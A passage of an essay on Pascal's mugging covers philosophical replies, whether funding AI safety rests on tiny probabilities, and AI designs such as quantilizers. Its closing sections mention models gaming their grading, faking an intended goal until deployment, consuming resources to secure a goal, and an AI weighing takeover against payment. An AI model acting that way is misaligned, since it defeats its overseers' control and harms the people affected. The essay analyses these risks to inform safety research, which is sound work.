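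The mugger then introduces his Boss. Whenever he promises x days, she says, 2ˣ colleagues will silently promise the same. Their number cancels the 1/2ˣ, so each possible x now adds

x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

to the expected number of days. This rises towards one millionth as x grows, so the total is infinite. Pascal gives the Boss's story a chance of only one in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing an infinite total by that number leaves it infinite. He can fix the sum with a schedule that falls exponentially, but he has no reason to adopt one except that he wants to keep his wallet.

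Hiller and Hasan's solution resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Another stranger might reward Pascal for refusing the mugger, and he has no reason to expect more from the possible outcomes of handing over his wallet than from those of refusing. They add that the offer is evidence against the mugger, because a being who could grant quadrillions of days of bliss would have little need for a wallet.

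That evidence would make the mugger less credible by some factor, but if the factor stays the same as the promise grows, a bigger promise can make up for it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the two sides balancing. Yudkowsky had already objected to this kind of answer in 2007, arguing that the smallest imbalance matters when the stakes are large enough. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal should judge by his own evidence, which favours neither side. They accept that he might have to pay if the totals were unequal.

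### A pint of beer and the weekly shop

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* restores another idea from the forum discussion, that the problem can arise without a mugger. In the dialogue, set in a pub, a stranger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague. The brewery that makes the descendant's beer also develops vaccines, and will finish one in time only if it receives another £2 for its electricity bill. The descendant should therefore buy the stranger a pint.

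Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, for a combined probability of one in a quadrillion. If the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, about ten quadrillion lives are at stake, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, but the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

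The mugger then warns Pascal that every other decision he makes will be like this one. Driving to one of two shops would take him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the same shop has calming blue packaging, which might stop some future leader from making a rash decision. The mugger grants that anyone can invent such stories for either shop, but denies that the risks are exactly equal. Whichever shop carries slightly less risk of extinction will have the higher expected utility, and Pascal will have to spend his life working out which it is.

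Hiller and Hasan think at least some of these risks cancel out. That seems reasonable for the colour of the packaging, but less so for the plague, because a vaccine is more likely to help against a plague than to cause one. Balfour's case is also harder to dismiss than Bostrom's, because it involves no magic and its estimate of future lives comes from published work on existential risk.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell drops the assumption of a perfect reasoner. He imagines a gang of muggers that preys on people who maximise an unbounded utility function. Each mugger asks how probable the victim thinks it is that he will keep his promise, then offers a prize large enough to make up for a low probability. Pascal's friend Arnauld suggests that Pascal plan ahead for his own errors.

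Suppose two types of mugger are equally common. The chance that a mugger is honest is 10⁻¹⁶ for one type and 10⁻²⁰ for the other, so the average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Pascal cannot tell the types apart, so his guess about a mugger's type is no better than chance. Based on that guess, each mugger's prize appears to be worth 1.5 days for every day Pascal gives up.

| Pascal's guess | Days offered | Expected days, allowing for error | Best plan |
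|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | about 0.75 | refuse |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | about 7,500 | pay |

Pascal should plan to refuse muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. Allowing for error changes which offers he should accept, but some offers will always be large enough that he should accept them.

Someone who is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a chance by a factor of ten will, on average, estimate it at about five times the true figure. Russell concludes that people who expect such errors should plan to scale down the expected value of long shots, except when their estimate of the chance is already surprisingly low.

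### Outlandish or merely unlikely?

Kaczmarek tries to separate muggings from other long shots with a pair of cases. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for your pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but would refuse the man's and accept the warlord's.

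The two cases don't yet show that magic makes the difference. If the medicine would save five million children and the chance of snow is one in a million, playing saves five lives in expectation. The spell has the same expected value only if its chance of working is 5 in 10¹⁵. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a billion would therefore treat the two cases just as Kaczmarek does. A fairer comparison would put a quadrillion lives at stake in the warlord's offer and give it odds similar to the spell's, for instance by requiring snow and then 28 heads in a row. It is less obvious that everyone would play that game.

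Kaczmarek's explanation draws on Duncan Pritchard's point that an improbable event can still happen easily. Ten heads in a row are unlikely, but nothing about the world has to be different for that to happen. The spell, by contrast, would overturn our understanding of the laws of nature. Kaczmarek first suggests that people may ignore any outcome that is far enough from their best model of the world, and then shows why this doesn't work.

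Physicists disagree about which model is best. Suppose a device in your garage will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory, loop quantum gravity, is true. You think the two theories are equally likely. The disaster has a distance of 1 from string theory and 100 from loop quantum gravity, so its average distance is 50.5. If that is far enough for the disaster to be ignored, you may ignore a 50% chance of destroying the world.

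A second example involves three models and three possible events. The table gives each event's distance from each model.

| | Model 1 (49% likely) | Model 2 (49% likely) | Model 3 (2% likely) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| Event 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
| Event 3 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

If the cut-off is 100, you may ignore events 1 and 3 and treat event 2 as certain, even though the only model in which event 2 is a natural outcome is 2% likely.

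Kaczmarek therefore revises the principle so that an outcome is outlandish if it occurs only in models that the agent barely believes and that together receive a tiny share of the agent's confidence. Snow in Los Angeles fits models that almost everyone accepts, so the agent should calculate the expected value of Moonshot. The spell fits no such model, so the agent may treat Mugger as a sure loss of pocket change.

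Several difficulties remain, and Kaczmarek admits most of them. Philosophers have not settled how to measure the distance between possible worlds, and the same problem applies to measuring how far an event departs from a model. The principle also permits a plainly worse choice. If two outlandish bets are equally unlikely and the first pays twice as much, an agent may ignore the first prize, count the second and choose the second bet. Forbidding people to count outlandish prizes would prevent this, but Kaczmarek leans towards letting them gamble if they wish. The warlord may also be lying, so a fanatic can still lose money to a swindler who tells an ordinary story.

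Kaczmarek replies that a swindler who keeps raising the prize must eventually promise something that no person could do. But Balfour's stranger raises the stakes to ten quadrillion lives with a story about a plague, a vaccine and an unpaid electricity bill, none of which breaks a law of nature. The revised principle also depends on a "tiny share" of confidence, so it brings back a probability threshold, applied to models rather than outcomes.

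Martin Smith (not the Nicholas Smith who defended ignoring small probabilities) independently reached a similar idea in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*. He identifies the risks that people may ignore by how abnormal they are. *Three conceptions of risk* explains that on this "normic" account, a risk is greater the more normal it would be for the event to occur.

This avoids the problem with the two vaccines, where a probability threshold gave different verdicts depending on how finely one divided the outcomes. Small probabilities add up to larger ones, but grouping highly abnormal outcomes together does not make them less abnormal. If a house might contain either of two types of asbestos, and it would be highly abnormal to find the first type and highly abnormal to find the second, then it would also be highly abnormal to find at least one of them.

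The two proposals can disagree about ordinary long shots. Kaczmarek thinks that Smith's theory would allow people to ignore the chance of snow in Moonshot, presumably because snow in Los Angeles is abnormal even though it breaks no law of nature. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that any threshold rule will either require people to ignore risks that matter, such as the sure death of a person, or be unusable for people with limited information and reasoning power. Smith answered three of their objections to his theory in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

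Kaczmarek's principle does not solve the formal problem. Someone who ignores magic must still decide whether to bet on a fair coin landing heads 332 times in a row, since that sequence is no more outlandish than any other. Kaczmarek accepts this and aims only to show that a fanatic need not be an easy target for muggers.

### How to tell which reading is right

For now, the problem in the journals and Yudkowsky's original look like two different problems that share an example, partly because an answer to one may not answer the other. Bounded utility is the best candidate for answering both, because it limits what any promise can be worth. But if the utility of x happy days is x / (x + 10¹⁰⁰), the agent will still accept Bostrom's final offer, since 10¹⁸ days are far too few for the ceiling to matter. Refusing the offer requires a much lower ceiling, and the theorems don't determine how low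 it should be.

Evidence about real long shots would be more important. A researcher could collect past claims that some project would have a large effect, sort them by the size of the claimed effect, and check how often they came true. If the success rate fell more slowly than the claimed effects grew, the expected value of big claims would keep rising even after careful estimation, and the question debated in the journals would matter a great deal in practice. If it fell faster, correcting the probabilities would make most real long shots look worse than safe bets, so this step, which the formal papers leave out, would settle most cases.

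Such a study could be informative about charities and research projects, but not about the mugger. A sample of 10,000 claims provides almost no evidence about chances far below 1 in 10,000, and Bostrom's Pascal is considering a chance a trillion times smaller than that. To apply the results to his case, the researcher would have to assume how quickly credibility keeps falling as promises grow, which is what Baumann and his critic disagree about.

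## Does the case for AI safety work depend on tiny probabilities?

People compare charities that try to prevent an AI catastrophe to Pascal's mugging more often than any other real long shot. The comparison tends to confuse the probability that AI causes a catastrophe with the probability that a particular donor or researcher prevents one. The second is always much smaller, because it requires that a catastrophe would otherwise happen, that safety work can stop it, and that this one person's contribution makes the difference.

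Petra Kosonen's working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* has figures for both. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Kosonen assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction in the next 100 years, and that $1 billion of safety work would remove one hundredth of that risk:

- Effect of $1 billion: 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000
- Effect of $10,000: 1 in 10 billion

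She considers these assumptions conservative. A 0.1% chance of extinction is plainly worth a government's attention, but it is much less clear how a donor should treat a 1 in 10 billion chance.

### Astronomical stakes

The charge that AI safety is a mugging draws on Bostrom's estimates of how much an extinction would cost. His 2013 article on existential risk starts with a modest future in which the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

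10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred times a million, as he claimed. If our descendants settle the reachable universe and run minds on computers, his estimate rises to 10⁵² lives. In 2003 he had compared safety with speed, and concluded that a single percentage point less risk would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years.

If 10⁵² lives are at stake, even a tiny reduction in the risk of doom can save many lives in expectation. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, objected in 2015 that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to use them. If a donation lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation. If it lowers the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves 10⁻¹³ of a life. Both probabilities are too small to grasp intuitively, but the choice between them determines whether the donation is the best in history or worthless.

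This is a good objection to picking a tiny number and multiplying. It is weaker against estimates like Kosonen's. He starts with the risk, estimates how much of it the whole field could remove, and then calculates the donor's share of that reduction. Each step is a guess, but people can use evidence to argue about it.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky had complained about the comparison with Pascal before anyone at GiveWell criticised his institute. His March 2009 post *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* was partly about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. When someone says that cryonics might add a thousand years of life, someone else replies that this is just Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky answered that the size of the payoff is not what is wrong with the wager, because a large payoff doesn't mean that the probability is small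 or that opposite possibilities cancel it out.

That leaves open how large the probability is in a given case, which was Karnofsky's concern. GiveWell (2010) had said that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but it did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) explained why at length in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He thought the Institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong as well as badly argued, doubted that its staff and structure suited the task, and thought its work might make a catastrophe more likely.

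If a donation is as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, its expected value is zero however many lives are at stake, and the donor can refuse without a theory of small probabilities. Karnofsky also rejected the argument that even a small chance that the Institute was right was reason enough to support it. He noted that the Institute's own representatives asked for support only if it had strong arguments and worked effectively.

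MIRI (2014), an edited record of emails between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and others, contains a joking history of the quarrel. In it, LessWrong readers respond to Karnofsky's criticism with "But if there's even a chance!" and he calls the reasoning invalid. Yudkowsky agreed that it was invalid. In a separate forum exchange, he wrote that he had coined "Pascal's mugging" as the name of a fallacy, and that people who work on existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts. He argued that some ways of reducing the risk have at least a medium chance of working, so if money can move freely between projects, those will beat the ones with a tiny chance.

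Karnofsky agreed that a vast possible gain does not disqualify a charity. He said his 2011 Bayesian adjustment counted only against a charity that relied on the size of the stakes instead of making a strong case that it could have an impact. So by then the two men disagreed mostly about the factual question of whether the Institute had a reasonable chance of helping.

Yudkowsky wrote that when a large effort will either succeed or fail, each extra dollar can account for only a tiny part of the probability of success, and that this doesn't make donating a Pascal's wager. It would be one only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

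A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum essay about the mugging suggested much the same test with numbers. If humanity spends $70 billion on existential risk over 20 years, that pays for ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant had a one in ten million chance of saving humanity, the grants together would probably succeed. If each had a one in a trillion chance, together they would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the commenter would be much more sceptical. The test is appealing, but it needs a reason why a donor should judge a grant by what all the other grants achieve.

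### What the funders did

Karnofsky changed his mind about the cause, and to some extent about the organisation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, made risks from advanced AI a priority in 2016 under his leadership. It gave the former Singularity Institute $500,000 that year and $3.75 million the next.

In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's policy of "worldview diversification", which is to put significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. It therefore did not move all its money to the cause with the highest estimated stakes. One worldview might give full weight to people in the far future, another might favour well-tested help for people alive today, and a third might put animals first.

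Suppose a funder has $100 million and gives 20% credence to a worldview on which reducing existential risk does a million times more good per dollar than anything else. If the funder maximises expected value across worldviews, all the money goes to existential risk, even if the credence is only 0.01%. If the funder instead divides the money in proportion to credence, existential risk gets $20 million at 20% credence and $10,000 at 0.01%, however high the claimed stakes are.

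Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) report that large philanthropists already use something like this proportional split to distribute billions of dollars, although no account of moral uncertainty in the literature supported it. They try to provide one by modelling the decision as a bargain between the theories. Open Philanthropy's policy was looser than strict proportionality. In either form, the split limits how much money can go to one worldview at the others' expense, but it doesn't restrict long shots within a worldview's share. A funder could divide its budget sensibly and then spend the whole existential-risk portion on projects with a one in a trillion chance of success.

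### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

The most systematic estimates come from a tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 and reported in 2023. They brought together 80 experts on particular risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. After months of exchanging arguments, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

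Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, and some people in the field have recently been far gloomier. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics of Karnofsky's adjustment and now runs Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

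These are two individuals' judgements, and a takeover or a very bad outcome need not mean extinction, so the numbers can't simply replace the tournament's. But even the lowest estimate here, 0.38%, is about 1 in 260, which is thousands of times higher than the chance of a planet-killing asteroid this century. Someone who rejects every form of fanaticism can still think a risk that large deserves a great deal of work.

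The donor's probability needs a separate estimate. For this, the table keeps Kosonen's guess that $1 billion removes one hundredth of the risk, on the added assumption that every dollar reduces the risk equally.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Effect of $1 billion | Effect of $3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Kosonen's assumption) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 29 billion |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 7.5 billion |
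| 3% (experts in the tournament) | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 950 million |
| 5% (a median expert estimate that Kosonen cites) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 570 million |

The donor's chance is fifty times higher in the bottom row than in the top row, but it is still tiny. The $3,500 column also depends heavily on the guess of one hundredth, for which there is much less evidence than for the risk itself. If safety research were useless, the donor's chance would be zero even if catastrophe were certain.

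### What $3,500 buys

Tarsney chose $3,500 because GiveWell estimated in January 2025 that vitamin A supplements could save a life for about that much. The safe bet is therefore one life. For the long shot he used biotechnology instead of AI, with deliberately cautious figures:

1. Take the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from all causes, and assume that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it. That gives a risk of 0.1%.
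2. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that $250 billion of biosecurity spending would remove at least 1% of the risk from biotechnology. That is an absolute reduction of 10⁻⁵.
3. Divide by the cost. Each dollar lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁵ / (2.5 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.
4. If humanity stays on Earth for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century, 10¹⁷ lives are at stake. Each dollar then saves 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 10¹⁷ = 4 lives in expectation.

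So $3,500 saves 14,000 lives in expectation, compared with one life for certain. The probability that it makes the difference is 3,500 × 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ = 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, or about 1 in 7 trillion. On these figures, even the full $250 billion would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the outcome, so biosecurity does poorly on the forum commenter's test. Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was much more optimistic in 2017, estimating that $100 billion could lower the total risk of extinction by one percentage point. On that estimate, $3,500 lowers it by 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

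A donor who does not maximise expected value may still have to choose the long shot over the safe bet, if the background uncertainty described in *Exceeding Expectations* makes the long shot dominate. For that to happen, the long shot's probability of success must exceed roughly the sure payoff divided by the background's interquartile range. Tarsney puts that range at 10¹⁴ human lives or more, mainly because nobody knows how many animals have lived or how well their lives went. He gets this figure even when an average vertebrate counts for only a ten-thousandth of a human. If the safe bet saves one life, the threshold is 10⁻¹⁴ or lower.

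The relevant probability is the chance that the donation prevents extinction and a vast, good future follows. Tarsney thinks it would be too pessimistic to give humanity less than a 1% chance of such a future if it survives the century, so he divides the probability of preventing extinction by 100. The last row applies the same steps to Kosonen's figures for AI.

| Basis of the estimate | $3,500 prevents extinction | …and a vast future follows | Above 10⁻¹⁴? |
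|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, cautious | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | No |
| All risks, Todd | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | Yes |
| AI, Kosonen | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | Yes |

A donor who is unsure which estimate is right can average them. Giving Todd's figure a 1% chance of being correct adds 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to the average, which alone passes the threshold. Tarsney concludes that giving to reduce existential risk very likely dominates giving to public health. If so, someone with bounded utility, or someone who discounts the tails, should agree with the expected value maximiser here.

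The conclusion depends on the size of the donor's background range. If the donor leaves animals out and the range falls to ten billion lives, the threshold rises to 10⁻¹⁰ and all three estimates fall below it. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney had said only that the threshold was probably no greater than 10⁻⁹ and might be considerably smaller. He started in that paper from a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and thought that a longtermist project could be rationally optional even if it had the higher expected value.

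### Thorstad on the size of the future

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the other half of the multiplication. Preventing extinction this century secures a billion years of human life only if nothing else causes extinction in the meantime. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. Counting this one, a humanity that gets through the present century can expect to survive 1/r centuries in all. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth

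f × r × v/r = f × v

In this model, even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, whether the risk is 1% or 20%, because the level of risk cancels out. Thorstad shows that here, and in a range of other models, pessimism about risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, because a humanity in constant danger has less of a future to save. People who believe that the danger is great, however, often take that as a reason to work on it before everything else.

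If each century has ten billion lives and a constant 1% risk of extinction, surviving this century is worth an expected 100 centuries, or 10¹² lives, instead of 10¹⁷. The cautious biosecurity estimate then comes to $25,000 per life saved, about seven times the price of saving one with vitamin A. On Kosonen's figures, AI safety is still cheaper than vitamin A. If $1 billion reduces extinction risk by 10⁻⁵, AI safety saves a life for $100, or for $2,000 if the total risk is 20% per century. The case for AI safety on these figures doesn't need an astronomical number of future lives, but at $2,000 per life, vitamin A would be cheaper if the guess about what $1 billion achieves were modestly too high.

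Defenders of the larger figures reply that the risk may not stay constant. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and the risk will drop permanently once humanity has grown wiser or settled other planets. Thorstad thinks this is probably false. Tarsney answers that it would be overconfident to give the hypothesis less than a 0.1% chance. A 0.1% chance of 10¹⁷ lives adds 10¹⁴ lives to the expected future, which brings the cost of biosecurity back to about $250 per life. Richard Yetter Chappell argues similarly that a single credible model with very high stakes is enough, even at 1% credence.

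Uncertainty about the size of the future also raises the expected number of lives. If the best guess is 10¹⁷ lives, but 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ seem equally likely, the average of those two is about 5 × 10¹⁷, five times the best guess. In a more extreme case, a one in a billion billion chance of Bostrom's 10⁵² lives adds 10³⁴ lives to the expected total, more than everything else in the calculation combined.

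Thorstad calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit", because it assigns a probability to the disputed claim without offering much new evidence for it. This criticism seems fair, and the gambit also brings back the worry that the reply to Karnofsky was supposed to remove. A donor can sincerely believe that AI catastrophe is likely and that the field has a decent chance of preventing it, yet most of the expected value may still depend on a third probability, the chance that survival leads to an enormous future. If that chance is 10⁻¹⁸, the donor faces the same problem as in Pascal's mugging. A chance of 0.1% avoids that problem but still affects dominance. Replacing Tarsney's 1% with 0.1% lowers the biosecurity figure to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, further below the threshold, and the AI figure to 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, just above it.

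### Longtermism for people who ignore small chances

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill called the fanaticism objection one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. Their main answer was that society's chance of averting a catastrophe is not tiny. They estimated that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, and argued that it isn't fanatical to wear a bicycle helmet or a seat belt against a one in a million risk of death. They thought it less clear whether this answer works for a single donor. They added that research into alternatives to fanaticism was at an early stage, and that the first results suggested the drawbacks of avoiding it might be too great.

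Kosonen goes further and argues that longtermism survives even if people ignore small probabilities. As with the two vaccines, whether extinction is too improbable to consider depends on how one describes the risk. Extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 falls below any threshold, but extinction by a pandemic at some time this century does not. Tail discounting avoids this problem without discarding extinction. Kosonen thinks there is a real chance of a world so full of human and animal suffering that it is worse than an empty one, so extinction lies somewhere in the middle of the range of outcomes.

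A second objection is that the future is too small to matter so much without space settlement and digital minds, which a discounter may ignore. Kosonen compares ways to spend $10,000. Giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation saves 2.5 lives. She estimates that spending it on pandemic prevention would reduce risk by 1 in 50 trillion, and spending it on asteroid detection by 1 in 33,000 trillion. The table shows the expected lives saved by the alternatives, assuming 11 billion people are alive at a time and each lives for 80 years.

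| Humanity survives for | Future people | AI safety | Pandemic prevention | Asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,000 years | 12 trillion | 1,200 | 0.24 | 0.0004 |
| 1 million years | 140 trillion | 14,000 | 2.8 | 0.004 |
| 1 billion years | 140,000 trillion | 14 million | 2,800 | 4.2 |

AI safety comes out ahead in every row. Kosonen calculates that it does better than malaria nets if humanity lasts only another 265 years. Asteroid detection needs about 600 million years. The result for AI safety fits Thorstad's model, where it also held up with a short future.

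For someone who ignores tiny probabilities, the hardest objection to AI safety work is that one person's chance of making a difference is negligible. Kosonen replies with an example in which an asteroid is approaching and the only defences are ten million cheap missiles, each with an independent one in a million chance of deflecting it. Firing them all would almost certainly work, but if each operator ignores a one in a million chance, nobody fires and everyone dies. Kosonen concludes that people plausibly ought to consider the probability that they make a difference together.

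A commenter on the *Summary* doubts that a utilitarian can say this. An operator controls only one missile and cannot choose what all ten million do. If the others are going to fire, one more missile adds almost nothing to the probability of success, and if they are not, it adds one in a million. Caring about the collective probability seems to require a further principle, such as following the rule that would be best if everyone followed it, or treating one's own choice as evidence of what similar people will do. The commenter is not convinced by the first principle and finds the second plausible, but thinks it makes enough difference only if one counts similar agents across a vast multiverse. The commenter considers such a multiverse fairly likely, and so still finds longtermism plausible.

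Without such a principle, a discounter's verdict on a $10,000 gift depends on the threshold. Buffon ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, so under his rule a reduction of 1 in 10 billion is far too small to count and the donor should buy malaria nets. Under Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is far lower than that reduction, the donor should count the gifts to AI safety and pandemic prevention in full and ignore only the one for asteroids.

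## Did the worry change how AI systems are designed?

Yudkowsky wrote his 2007 post for people who might build an AI, and he wanted a method of reasoning that no stranger could exploit by naming a large number. Several later designs would resist this kind of exploitation, but that alone does not show that the post influenced them, because engineers can arrive at the same design for other reasons. A document that cites the problem or gives it as a reason for the design would be better evidence.

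The worry did influence the theory of ideal agents, since de Blanc wrote his theorems in response to the mugging. There is much less evidence that it influenced practical designs. Mild optimisation and the quantilizer are the two ideas from Yudkowsky's circle that look most like answers to the mugger, but their stated purpose is different. The closest match is a 2026 proposal to make AI systems averse to risk, which applies the logic of the fanaticism problem to an AI that might rebel but does not cite the fanaticism literature.

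### Painting one car pink

Mild optimisation means building an AI that does not pursue its goal to the extreme. *Mild optimization*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, uses the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. The AI should stop after painting one car rather than fill the galaxies with pink cars.

Capping an AI's utility is the best-known way to escape fanaticism, but it doesn't make the AI mild. Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Promises of more pink cars won't sway it, because extra cars add no utility. But it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. It may therefore use up all the matter within reach to make success slightly more likely.

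The car-painting AI resembles a fanatic in that tiny changes in probability determine what it does. But the fanatical donor gives up something valuable, a life that the safe bet would have saved, while the AI assigns no value to anything it uses up.

Another approach is to let the AI accept any plan whose expected utility is at least 0.95. The AI may then stop after one car, but the rule doesn't require it to. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, and so does a plan to build a second AI that maximises without restraint. *Mild optimization* treats the central difficulty as keeping a mild AI mild when it can modify itself or delegate the work.

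The wiki entry recommends mildness because intense optimisation makes every flaw in a system more dangerous. If the designers specify the goal slightly wrong, an AI that pursues it moderately may do little harm, but one that pursues it to the limit may find a plan that makes the mistake disastrous. This danger does not depend on small probabilities, and the entry does not mention Pascal's mugging.

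### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, designed the best-known mild agent, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which is a list of possible actions with a probability for each. The designers need to trust this distribution. It might describe what a competent person would do in the same position, for example. The quantilizer then works as follows:

1. Estimate the expected utility of each action and rank the actions from best to worst.
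2. Go down the ranking until the actions included have a total base probability of q, such as 0.01.
3. Discard the rest, and choose at random among the remaining actions in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 0.01, the agent picks at random from the best 1% of what the trusted person might do. Discarding the other 99% makes each remaining action 100 times (1/q) as likely as before, so an action with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ has at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of being chosen, however high its estimated utility.

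The same limit applies to harm that the utility function leaves out. If actions drawn from the base distribution cause an average of one unit of this harm, the quantilizer causes an average of at most 1/q units. Designers can rely on this limit without knowing what the harm is, as long as they know that the trusted person would rarely cause much of it.

A quantilizer's response to a mugger depends on how often the trusted person would pay. The table gives the probability that the quantilizer pays when the mugger's promise is so large that paying ranks above every other action.

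| Chance that the trusted person pays | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 in 50 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Once paying ranks highest, a larger promise does not change the quantilizer's chance of paying. But the quantilizer always pays if the trusted person would pay with a probability of at least q. The rule limits how often the agent takes unusual actions but does not make the agent ignore unlikely outcomes, so it is not a form of small-probability discounting.

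The protection depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the trusted person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may have a 1 in 10 chance. Small risks also accumulate when the agent chooses repeatedly. If it takes an action with a probability of 10⁻⁷ each time, it has about a 63% chance of taking that action at least once in ten million independent choices, compared with 1% under the base distribution.

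Mildness also limits what the agent can achieve. If only one in a trillion of a person's possible plans would cure a disease, an agent that picks at random from the best 1% will almost never find it. Raising this fraction, q, makes the agent safer but less capable. *Mild optimization* adds that a very good long-run future may be improbable by present standards, in which case a quantilizer would tend to fall short of it.

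MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's paper, explains that the work was motivated by the concern that a utility function may not cover everything the operators care about. For example, an AI told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash because nothing in its instructions counts a crash as bad. Taylor was thus dealing with a mistake in the utilities, not the problem with probabilities that Yudkowsky's mugger exploits.

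A quantilizer behaves like an expected utility maximiser that faces an adversary. The adversary can make outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as the expected harm under ordinary behaviour stays within a fixed limit. If the limit is one unit, the adversary can attach a billion units of harm to an outcome that ordinarily has a one-in-a-billion chance. A tiny probability multiplied by enormous stakes therefore gives the agent a reason for caution, and it avoids betting everything on one improbable outcome.

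### No utility function to write down

One reason to think the worry had only slight influence is that companies now build AI by training a language model to predict text, then adjusting it with feedback on its answers and rewards for completed tasks. They don't write down a utility for every state of the world or install a Solomonoff prior. Most people would dismiss the stranger in *Pascal's Mugging*, and a language model has learned from their writing, so it may dismiss him too.

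Developers also cannot bound a language model's utility by changing a formula. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the proposal mentioned above, calls present alignment techniques "blunt instruments" and expects that training will not produce an exact utility function. The training problems it discusses are problems other than fanaticism, and they can arise even if a model never encounters a one-in-a-trillion chance. Developers may accidentally reward the wrong behaviour. A model may learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one, or pretend to have the intended goal until it is deployed.

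Meanwhile, the philosophers had turned to other decisions. *Exceeding Expectations* applies its theory to longtermists comparing projects, and the best-known examples in the journals concern donors, a boat captain and a dying patient. This work offers little help in designing a training run. Wyeth and Hutter do work on formal AI agents, but their limit on utility serves a technical purpose.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

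In Forethought's proposal, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider how to deal with an AI that has acquired the wrong goal, such as making paperclips, and might try to take over. MacAskill also co-wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism*.

One answer is to pay it. But suppose the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success. It will then rebel unless people offer it more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. They recommend the utility function

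u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

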